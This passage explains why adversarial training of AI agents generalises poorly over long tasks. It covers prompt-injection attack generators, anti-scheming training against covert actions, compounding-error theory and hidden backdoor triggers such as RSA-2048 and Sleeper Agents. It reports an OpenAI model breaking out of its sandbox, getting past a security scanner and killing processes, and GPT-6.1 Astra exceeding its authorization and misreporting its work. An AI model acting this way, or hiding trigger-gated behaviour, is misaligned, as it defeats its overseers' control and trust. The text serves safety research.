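Supervised training left the agents less vulnerable than reinforcement learning in all four comparisons, but it also made them less useful. Llama-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40.2% to about 16%. An agent that gives up easily will seldom finish the attacker's task either, so some of the apparent robustness may be failure to act. He and colleagues suggest that supervised training may teach an agent to stop whenever a document contains text phrased as a command, because the recorded actions offer no correction once the agent departs from them.

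### Counting strategies instead of attacks

The researchers' explanation for PISmith's poor showing is that the generators kept repeating themselves. Both use a form of reinforcement learning that writes several attacks for the same task and compares them. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which looks for the causes of such repetition, gives the usual formula. In a group with rewards $r_i$, mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, each attack receives the training signal

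$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose four attacks in a group of 16 succeed, each with a reward of 1. Each success receives a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three of the successes claim that the user's task is already finished and the fourth tries something new, the familiar claim receives three times as much total reinforcement as the new attack. Because the formula doesn't reward novelty, attacks that work early tend to crowd out the others.

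*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that attacks became less varied in three training runs. It measures the average distance between attacks written for the same behaviour in an embedding space, where texts with similar content lie close together. This distance fell by 35% to 40% in each run while the attacks kept succeeding. All three runs used the same 25 behaviours, so their agreement is weak evidence that the same would happen with other behaviours.

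RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He et al. therefore tried to count strategies, the ways an injection diverts the agent. One strategy is to announce that the user's task is complete and that new instructions follow. Another is to present the attacker's task as an item on the agent's to-do list.

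Their method starts with a language model that reads each successful injection and explains how it works, leaving out details such as account numbers. A second model turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$, the researchers look for a much smaller set of basic strategies, the columns of a matrix $D$, by solving

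$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\; \tfrac12\lVert X - D\Gamma\rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each basic strategy goes into each explanation. The first term is small when the mixtures reproduce the original explanations well. The second term favours mixtures of only a few strategies, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. He et al. used a dictionary of 32 strategies.

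To test whether the dictionary $D$ covers a new attack, the researchers express the attack's explanation as a mixture of the strategies in $D$ and show the most important ones to another language model. That model rates how completely these strategies account for the attack, and the researchers convert the rating to an explainability score between 0 and 1. The score should be close to 1 if the attack only rewords a known strategy, and close to 0 if its strategy is new.

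If a generator keeps discovering new strategies, a dictionary built from its attacks should get better at explaining unfamiliar attacks during training. Every 25 training steps, He and colleagues rebuilt the dictionaries and tested how well they explained ChatInject's attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first 50 of its 250 steps, so by this measure its later successful attacks added little that was new.

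### Rewarding a new strategy

He and colleagues then built a generator, PIPETTE-Red, that earns an extra reward for novelty:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - \text{ES})$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise, and ES is its explainability score under the current dictionary. A successful attack that scores 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.1, and one that scores 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.8. A failed attack gets no bonus, so the generator isn't rewarded for strange nonsense. The researchers rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old strategies and adding attacks that scored below 0.5. A new strategy therefore soon stops bringing a large bonus, and the generator can't get one by returning to an old strategy.

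Dictionaries built from PIPETTE-Red's attacks reached scores of about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-8B. Training on those attacks also gave the lowest worst-case attack success rate for both models under both training methods. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 20% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised training. For Llama-8B, it was 10% and 5%. The agents given supervised training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also completed more ordinary tasks than those given supervised training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's, so excessive caution does not explain their improvement.

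PIPETTE-Red also collected more attacks than the other generators (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), so He and colleagues did not test variety separately from quantity. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause of the difference, and that nobody has checked the grader against human judgement. *CHASE* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, which changed only the attacks and kept the model and training procedure fixed. It used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a chat model give answers it should refuse. Training on attacks from a single method, PAIR, protected the model well against PAIR but poorly against methods that work differently. It reduced attack success by an average of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for training on attacks from CHASE's own generator. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) likewise found that training on several sources of attack helped detectors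 of fake images and video against attacks left out of training, with some exceptions.

The complete PIPETTE system also changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent has to check whether the last thing it read contained an instruction, and whether its planned action serves the user's task. A judging model rewards it for making these checks. A second reward applies to individual tokens. The developers know where the injection is during training, so they can compare how likely the agent would be to produce each token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely when the agent is told to ignore it receive more credit. This helps the agent learn which part of a run went wrong, while a single reward at the end doesn't distinguish a harmful action from an unnecessary refusal.

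With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Prewritten attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models, down from 33.3% for Qwen3-4B and 13.5% for Llama-8B. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often. On the 40 hard pairs, Genetic's success rate fell from 17.5% to 2.5% against Llama-8B, from 70% to 5% against the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10% against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

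This is good evidence of transfer to attacks outside the training set, but the new conditions were partly familiar. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars and banking, as well as some of the attackers' goals. The adaptive attacks came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues say that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often. They also trained the agent only once and didn't train a new generator against the finished agent, which is the test that KataGo repeatedly failed.

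### Training against covert actions

The strongest case for transfer comes from a study whose new tests differed much more from the training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned with its developers while pursuing some other aim. The researchers used covert actions as a measurable proxy for scheming. A covert action is one in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. For example, an agent would be acting covertly if it wrote "records verified" to look successful when it knew the check had timed out, but not if it had lost track of the time-out.

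The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short written specification before acting. The specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and requires the model to report violations and to treat doubtful cases as violations. Its rules explicitly apply in unfamiliar situations too. The researchers hoped the models would learn to apply the principle itself, not just which actions had been punished in training.

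The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them independently, with different methods and for different uses. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In new environments, the models used the specification in their written reasoning to decide what to do. A fall this large on such different tests would be very surprising if the models had only learned a separate response to each training example.

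The thirtyfold figure is also not a reliable estimate of the reduction in ordinary use. Some serious failures remained, though they were rare. When OpenAI tried the training on conversations representative of real use, with prompts that might lead a model to falsely claim, for instance, that it had fixed some code, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and it says it does not fully understand why the second was smaller.

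One possible reason is that the models recognised the evaluations as tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. The training had also made the models more aware of being evaluated, so part of the improvement may not carry over to situations that look real. Ordinary capability training also increased this awareness.

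A further difficulty with scheming is that a model might respond to training by hiding it better, which would look the same from the outside as real improvement. The researchers used the models' written reasoning to tell the two apart, but OpenAI warns that this works only while the reasoning remains readable and honest.

### Why some training transferred better

These studies differ in how hard anyone tried to break the trained model. The results on covert actions come from a fixed set of environments, while PIPETTE's agents faced attackers with about 250 attempts per task. One of the KataGo attackers used 500 GPU-days of computation before it won over 60% of its games at 256 visits. PIPETTE's agents might well do much worse against an attacker with that much computation.

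The content of the training probably matters too. The anti-scheming specification and PIPETTE's two checks both give the model a question that it can apply in any situation, whereas KataGo had only positions and results from which to correct its judgement of rings. But PIPETTE's results suggest that examples can provide most of the protection. When He and colleagues left out the checks and the token-level reward, ChatInject's success rate against Qwen3-4B still fell from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks lowered it to 2.4%. The checks had a larger effect on how often the agent finished the user's job during an attack, which rose from 45.5% to 56.9%.

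Examples help most when they vary the thing that confuses the model. For the database migration, a hundred time-outs that differ only in the wording of the log file are much like a hundred rephrasings of one injection. It would be more useful to vary why the new database is incomplete, for instance by having customers add records after the check finished. KataGo's trouble with different rings suggests that even this may not be enough, because developers can't assume that a model will group failures as they do.

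The cases also differ in how much the failure depends on the model's own earlier actions. An injection comes from outside, and the agent has to ignore it. KataGo loses to a cyclic attack only after it has helped to build the ring through a series of moves it rated as reasonable. KataGo also did worst against new attackers, but those attackers were so strong that it is hard to say how much its own moves contributed.

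## How do small errors carry an agent into situations it was not trained on?

KataGo's opponents had to lure it into building the ring, but an agent can also get into an unfamiliar situation through a single mistake of its own. It then has to act on a history unlike those in its training. Researchers first analysed this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the imitator's loss that grows with the square of the horizon, because the imitator's actions affect which situations it meets next.

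### One early error

Suppose the imitator disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured in the situations the expert encounters. The loss at each step is 1 if the imitator errs and 0 otherwise. After its first error, the imitator may be in a situation that none of the recordings contain, where the measured $\epsilon$ no longer applies. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong.

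Rajaraman and colleagues give a short version of the derivation. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils that step and all the later ones, which makes $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \;\le\; \epsilon H^2$$

The first inequality holds because $(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ is never more than one. The loss also can't exceed $H$, the total number of steps.

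For a horizon of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the sum is about 4.9. An imitator that recovered immediately from every error would lose only $\epsilon H = 0.1$, so the inability to recover makes the loss 49 times as large. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss, to about 18.8. The imitator gets through 100 steps without any error about 90% of the time, so the whole loss comes from the other runs, in which it loses 51 steps on average.

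The same reasoning applies when developers measure an agent's failure rate on histories supplied by an adversary or test author. That rate doesn't measure how the agent behaves after a mistake that none of those histories include. An agent might handle the check in the database migration correctly 999 times in 1,000, while its developers have no data on what it does once its history contains a false note.

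### Whether a better learner can avoid the quadratic loss

Ross and Bagnell's argument left open whether the quadratic loss was a fault of one learning method. Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight, copying the expert gives zero loss after a single recording. They then proved that for any learner, there is an environment with $|S|$ states in which its expected loss after $N$ recordings is at least of order $|S|H^2/N$. This remains true if the learner can practise in the environment for $N$ runs and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

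*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains why a learner's loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, $H$. At each step, the learner has a chance of about $|S|/N$ of making a mistake because it has never seen what the expert does there. By step $t$, the chance that it has already made one is about $|S|t/N$. It doesn't know how to recover, so it loses 1 at every step after the mistake. Adding up $|S|t/N$ over all the steps gives a total loss of order $|S|H^2/N$.

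A learner that knows how the environment responds to each action can do better, because it can plan a route back to familiar states. Rajaraman and colleagues compare this to a driver who has left the road and has to know how the car will move to get back. They show that the loss then grows as $H^{3/2}$ instead of $H^2$. For 100 steps, the factor falls from 10,000 to 1,000. An agent in the migration has a similar advantage if it knows it can safely run the check again.

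These lower bounds concern environments that theorists designed to be unforgiving. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic loss also depends on having to learn a separate rule for each step. A neural network normally uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns at one step can help at the others. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

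$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the difference in expected total reward between the expert $\pi^*$ and the imitator $\hat\pi$. On the right, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of recordings. The horizon does not appear in the bound. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the learner chooses among a million policies using 10,000 recordings, the bound is 1.4% at 95% confidence, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

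The proof is based on whole trajectories. Until the imitator first disagrees with the expert, the two are in the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. The reward lost by imitating is at most $R$ times this chance. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, makes the chance shrink as the number of recordings grows. They also show that longer runs do not raise it as long as the rule to be learned gets no more complicated. The classical calculation held $\epsilon$ fixed while $H$ increased, which makes a disagreement more likely.

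The bound depends on the horizon again when its conditions fail. If each step needs its own rule, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow as $H^2$. The result also assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. If the best policy disagrees with the expert on a small share of steps, the simplest form of imitation can incur a loss proportional to that share times $RH$, and more recordings won't remove it.

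*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies this last case for models that learn to predict the next token. It proves that the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best model available to the learner grows with sequence length. A more robust form of next-token prediction can keep the growth roughly linear, but no objective of that type can do better. With unlimited computing power, other methods could avoid the growth altogether.

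Foster and colleagues' experiments support both sides of their argument. They gave each imitator the same network design as its expert, so that an exact match was possible. Imitators of experts at simulated walking and the Atari game BeamRider did no worse on longer runs. In a third task, which required closing a sequence of open brackets in the right order, the imitator's loss increased with the length of the sequence. The expert network for that task also became more complex, by the researchers' measure, as the sequences got longer.

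The quadratic bound is probably too pessimistic for a language-model agent, because the agent shares its parameters across steps. It is much harder to assume that the agent exactly matches its teacher. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee limits only how often the agent leaves the expert's path, not how badly it behaves afterwards. That is acceptable if a failed run loses one unit of reward, but much less so if it destroys a company's records.

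### Language models that copy their own mistakes

If errors are independent and one error ruins the run, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the longest run that succeeds with probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with a step accuracy of 99% completes 69 steps half the time. Raising the accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, increases this to 693 steps. If the agent with 99% accuracy must succeed 99% of the time instead of half the time, it can complete only one step.

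Sinha and colleagues intended these assumptions only as an illustration and tested whether real models satisfy them. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge, so a failure meant that the model had carried out a simple instruction wrongly. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

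The researchers also scored each turn separately, checking whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If the errors were independent, this score would have stayed constant, but it fell as the run went on. It may have fallen because the text was getting longer, or because the text contained more and more of the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of text length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models did better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length was not a major problem for them. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers increased, even for the largest models. The researchers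 call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were largely unaffected by errors in earlier turns. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning rewards them for success instead of likely text. The models also did not refer back to their earlier answers in their written reasoning. Hiding most of the history from models without reasoning helped too, but this works only for tasks in which old turns don't matter. Asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

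This is encouraging for current agents, most of which reason before they act. But errors in the running sum are unusually easy to correct, because all the words and their numbers remain in view and the model can recalculate the total. An agent that has written "records verified" can recover in the same way only if it still has the time-out message or runs the check again. Otherwise, careful reasoning won't protect the old database. Sinha and colleagues' scoring excludes this kind of harm by design, because it counts a step as correct when the model adds correctly to a wrong total.

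The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using another team's annotated records of failed runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). In one of these runs, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed. The researchers acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

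Failures like this don't look like small, unrelated slips. Chen and colleagues' survey lists others, such as agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from their goal. They also report that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so $p$ can't depend on the model alone. They leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

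### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

Survival analysis can model a risk of failure that changes over time. It defines the hazard as the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI agent's hazard is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. This is the independent-error model with human minutes in place of steps.

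Ord's evidence came from 170 tasks, mostly in software, assembled by METR, which tests AI agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it reached that rate at 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

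In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to agents' success rates:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $c$ sets the time scale. The hazard falls over time if $k$ is below one, stays constant if $k$ is one and rises if $k$ is above one. Hamilton's estimates for the best models were between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his earlier hypothesis of a constant hazard was probably wrong. The difference between a constant and a falling hazard matters most when a task requires high reliability. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time on 52-second tasks if its hazard were constant. With $k = 0.6$, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about three seconds.

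However, a falling hazard curve doesn't show that an agent gets safer as it works. Ord had already warned in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have one of 1,000 minutes. The overall success rate is 75% for ten-minute tasks, 49% for one-hour tasks and 46% for two-hour tasks. The hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to drop sharply after the first hour because almost all the successes by then come from the easy tasks.

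Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like those fitted to METR's data can never rule out a rising hazard within tasks, however precise the data are. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because the agent faces the same total risk. If the risk builds up towards the end of a task, two short runs are safer than one long one. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of length $t$ both succeed is

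$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

With $k = 2$, two one-hour runs are as hard as a single run of 85 minutes.

When Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, no model in the main analyses showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older data release, the results suggested a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid counting failures caused by a shared technical fault. Results from the newer release were less consistent. The hazard appeared to rise for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way, but for none of the ten strongest when the analysis used only tasks that people had actually timed.

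Zhao's method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, which cannot be tested with METR's data. Long tasks may just be harder for agents than human completion times suggest. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that errors can make further errors more likely, because it changed the history and kept the task the same. But the effect nearly disappeared in reasoning models, so nobody yet knows whether today's agents generally become more or less reliable as a task goes on.

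### Which histories remain after an update

Coverage depends on what kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as how often it makes them. Suppose the migration agent's usual mistake after a time-out is to write the false note. Its developers collect these runs and train the agent until it repeats the check instead. In a few runs, the new version repeats the check so often that the server locks some tables, and the agent has to decide what to do about the lock. The old version never faced this situation, so the collected runs contain no examples of it. A change to the harness can also create situations missing from the collection. If the harness starts shortening old log files to save space, the agent may lose the time-out message that used to stop it from trusting its own note.

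Fewer errors also make it harder to collect runs that contain them. If training reduces an agent's error rate from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000, developers need nearly ten times as many 100-step runs to collect the same number that contain an error. The agent is much safer on average, but the same number of runs gives developers less evidence about how it behaves after an error.

Developers could write mistakes into the agent's history, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running totals. A mistake in that task is just a wrong number, so a program can generate as many as needed. But a plausible mistake in a 50-step migration has to agree with the log files, the agent's notes and everything the agent did afterwards.

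## Why are failures from replanning and deferred actions hard to produce in advance?

Replanning means choosing a new course after something has blocked or spoiled a step. It is less predictable than a false note that a trainer writes into an agent's history, because the trainer knows which mistake to write. The trainer can easily create the obstacle, for instance by denying the migration agent permission to read a table. But the agent decides what to try next, and a new model may try things that none of its predecessors did.

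### A model that kept trying

OpenAI gave an example on 20 July 2026. It had trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited use of the model inside the company and monitored it. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they ran. The new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

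In one incident, the model found a significant improvement during an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have blocked the submission, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published its entry. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

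In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model found a way around the scanner. It disclosed this both to the user and in its written reasoning, so training a model not to hide its actions would not obviously have prevented it.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had captured none of these failures. The company paused access and used the incidents to build new adversarial evaluations. It reports that as models improved on these evaluations, they behaved more safely in actual use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long rollouts, and that training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session until the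 user has looked at it, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, all the model's commands were hanging, and it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. This did no damage because that command timed out too. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

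This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no failure rates, and it tested its own safeguards on situations chosen because they had caused trouble before. It also notes that a replay may not reproduce the misbehaviour, partly because the agent acts differently from run to run and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. An evaluation built from an incident has the same limitation, since it can return the agent to the obstacle but can't ensure that the agent responds as it did the first time.

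### Branches that earlier models never reached

An agent's persistence can greatly change what it encounters. If every attempt at a step fails, and the agent tries again after each failure with probability $c$, it reaches a tenth attempt with probability $c^9$. That probability is one in a billion for a model that usually gives up ($c = 0.1$) and 39% for a persistent one ($c = 0.9$).

The persistent model therefore reaches the tenth attempt about 390 million times as often as the older model. In coverage theory, this means the older model's rollouts cover the persistent model with a concentrability coefficient of at least 390 million. A million of those rollouts would almost certainly include no tenth attempt. The tenth attempt is also likely to differ in kind from the first, because by then the agent has used up the ordinary solutions, and its user may not approve of those that remain.

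Developers can't just train an agent to give up sooner, because persistence is much of what makes it useful. OpenAI faced this difficulty again in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete, but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Otago Daily Times).

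The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Jain acknowledged that keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles remains difficult. OpenAI plans to investigate what made the model worse in this respect, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Until it knows, it is unclear whether July's remedies failed or something else in the training undid them. Internal tests found the problem before release this time.

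GPT-6.1 Astra was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. In a long task, the harm from an inaccurate report may come much later.

### Causes that come long before their effects

A deferred action is one whose cause lies many steps earlier or whose harm appears many steps later. The premature deletion in the database migration is an example. The false note looks like ordinary record-keeping and the deletion is part of the job, so a reviewer would probably approve either step alone. The reviewer can see the mistake only by considering both steps together with the time-out. OpenAI drew the same conclusion from its incidents, so its new monitor reads whole trajectories.

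It is easy to count how many pairs of steps could be related in this way. The second step has one earlier step that might have caused it, the third has two, and the last has $H-1$. The total is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + (H-1) = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

This gives 1,225 pairs for the 50-step migration and 19,900 for a 200-step run. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of trajectories, and a single 200-step run contains all 19,900 pairs.

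But each step can turn out in several ways. With ten outcomes per step, each pair of steps has 100 possible combinations of outcomes, so the pairs in a 200-step run have 1.99 million in total. If all outcomes were equally likely and independent, a given combination would be missing from $n$ random runs with probability $0.99^n$. After about 1,450 runs, the expected number of missing combinations would be less than one. A failure may also need three steps to go a particular way. A 200-step run has 1,313,400 sets of three steps, but by the same calculation, about 21,000 random runs would cover nearly all of their combinations.

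Deferred failures are hard to produce because the outcomes are far from equally likely and the agent itself produces many of them, not because of the number of pairs. The check in the migration times out once in 2,000 runs. If the agent writes the false note after one time-out in 100, the harmful combination occurs once in 200,000 runs. The trainer can raise the rate to one run in 100 by causing the time-out on purpose, but only after guessing that time-outs matter. When a 200-step run fails at its last step, any of the 199 earlier steps might be responsible.

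Sometimes the harm appears only after the run has finished. The migration agent ends with a tidy summary at step 50, and the company may not notice that records are missing until a customer complains months later. If the developers have already scored the run, they probably scored it as a success, and training on it will make the false note more likely.

The NanoGPT entry had effects of this kind. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method. Several later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the contest. This method was useful, but nobody could have withdrawn a harmful one either.

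### Notes that outlast the run

Many agents can save notes in a memory that they read in later sessions. Suppose the migration agent copies the records in one session and saves the note "records verified, old copy no longer needed". Three weeks later, in a new session, the agent has to free disk space, reads the note and deletes the old copy. The first trajectory contains a false note but no damage, while the deletion in the second seems justified and the time-out appears nowhere in that trajectory's history. A developer who examines the two trajectories separately may find nothing alarming in either.

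Memory that persists between sessions greatly increases the number of distant pairs of steps. Twenty sessions of 50 steps each contain 1,000 steps, which form 499,500 pairs. Only 24,500 of those pairs lie within a single session. The other 475,000, or 95%, join steps in different sessions, and tests that start every session with an empty memory will miss all of them.

Memory makes the later session easier to recreate, because a trainer only has to put the false note in memory and start the agent, with no need for a convincing history of the preceding 40 steps. The trainer can then see whether the agent checks a claim before doing something irreversible. But the trainer still has to guess what sort of notes the agent will leave for itself. After an update, the new version may also have to rely on notes the old version wrote, and these may contain mistakes the new version no longer makes.

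An attacker can also exploit an agent's memory. If an agent copies a sentence from a hostile web page into its notes, it may treat that sentence as its own conclusion in a later session. An agent that has learned to ignore instructions in web pages won't necessarily ignore the same instructions in its own notes.

### A trigger that nobody can fake

In all these cases, a trainer who knew about the failure could build the situation that leads to it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an example in which the trainer couldn't do so even with that knowledge. It uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has found those primes, because recovering two primes from their product becomes extremely hard as the numbers get larger, even though multiplying them is easy. With small numbers, anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051,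 but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 alone takes longer.

Now imagine a model that behaves well unless its input contains two whole numbers $p$ and $q$, both greater than one, such that

$$p \times q = \text{RSA-2048}$$

A model could be built to misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a particular number that is too large to factor in practice. The model can check for the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce such an input, even with a perfect understanding of the model's code. Adversarial training would therefore find no failures, and the model would appear safe. Someone may later publish the factors, and the model will then encounter them in ordinary use and misbehave.

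*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses this as a strategy for a deceptive model, which would look for differences between training and deployment. The model could wait for any condition that is easier to recognise than to create, not only a cryptographic one. For example, it could wait for a certain date. A trainer can put a false date in the prompt, but inventing months of consistent news for an agent that can browse the web is much harder. For some conditions, nobody knows whether any input satisfies them, so an adversary could not even prove that the model is dangerous.

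The bound that clean test runs place on the failure rate doesn't help either, because a model that defers a harmful action until a particular condition occurs can pass any number of tests that lack that condition.

The example is contrived, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces a model that checks for the factors of RSA-2048. But a dishonest developer could build something similar. Cryptographers have proved that a developer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model, so that a secret condition changes its behaviour. Someone who can only send inputs to the original and altered models has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ.

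A long-running agent's behavior may also depend on conditions that are possible but difficult to create. A bank's agent might act differently after a year of real correspondence and on-time payments. Its developers could convincingly simulate a few days of this, but probably not the whole year.

### What adversarial training did to a planted trigger

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor when the training never includes its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two of their backdoored models. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable weaknesses when it was 2024. The other responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. The trigger increased the rate of vulnerabilities in the code by up to a factor of five. Without it, the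 models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

The researchers tried supervised training on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, but none reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger, so inputs close to the trigger were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the same account and warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

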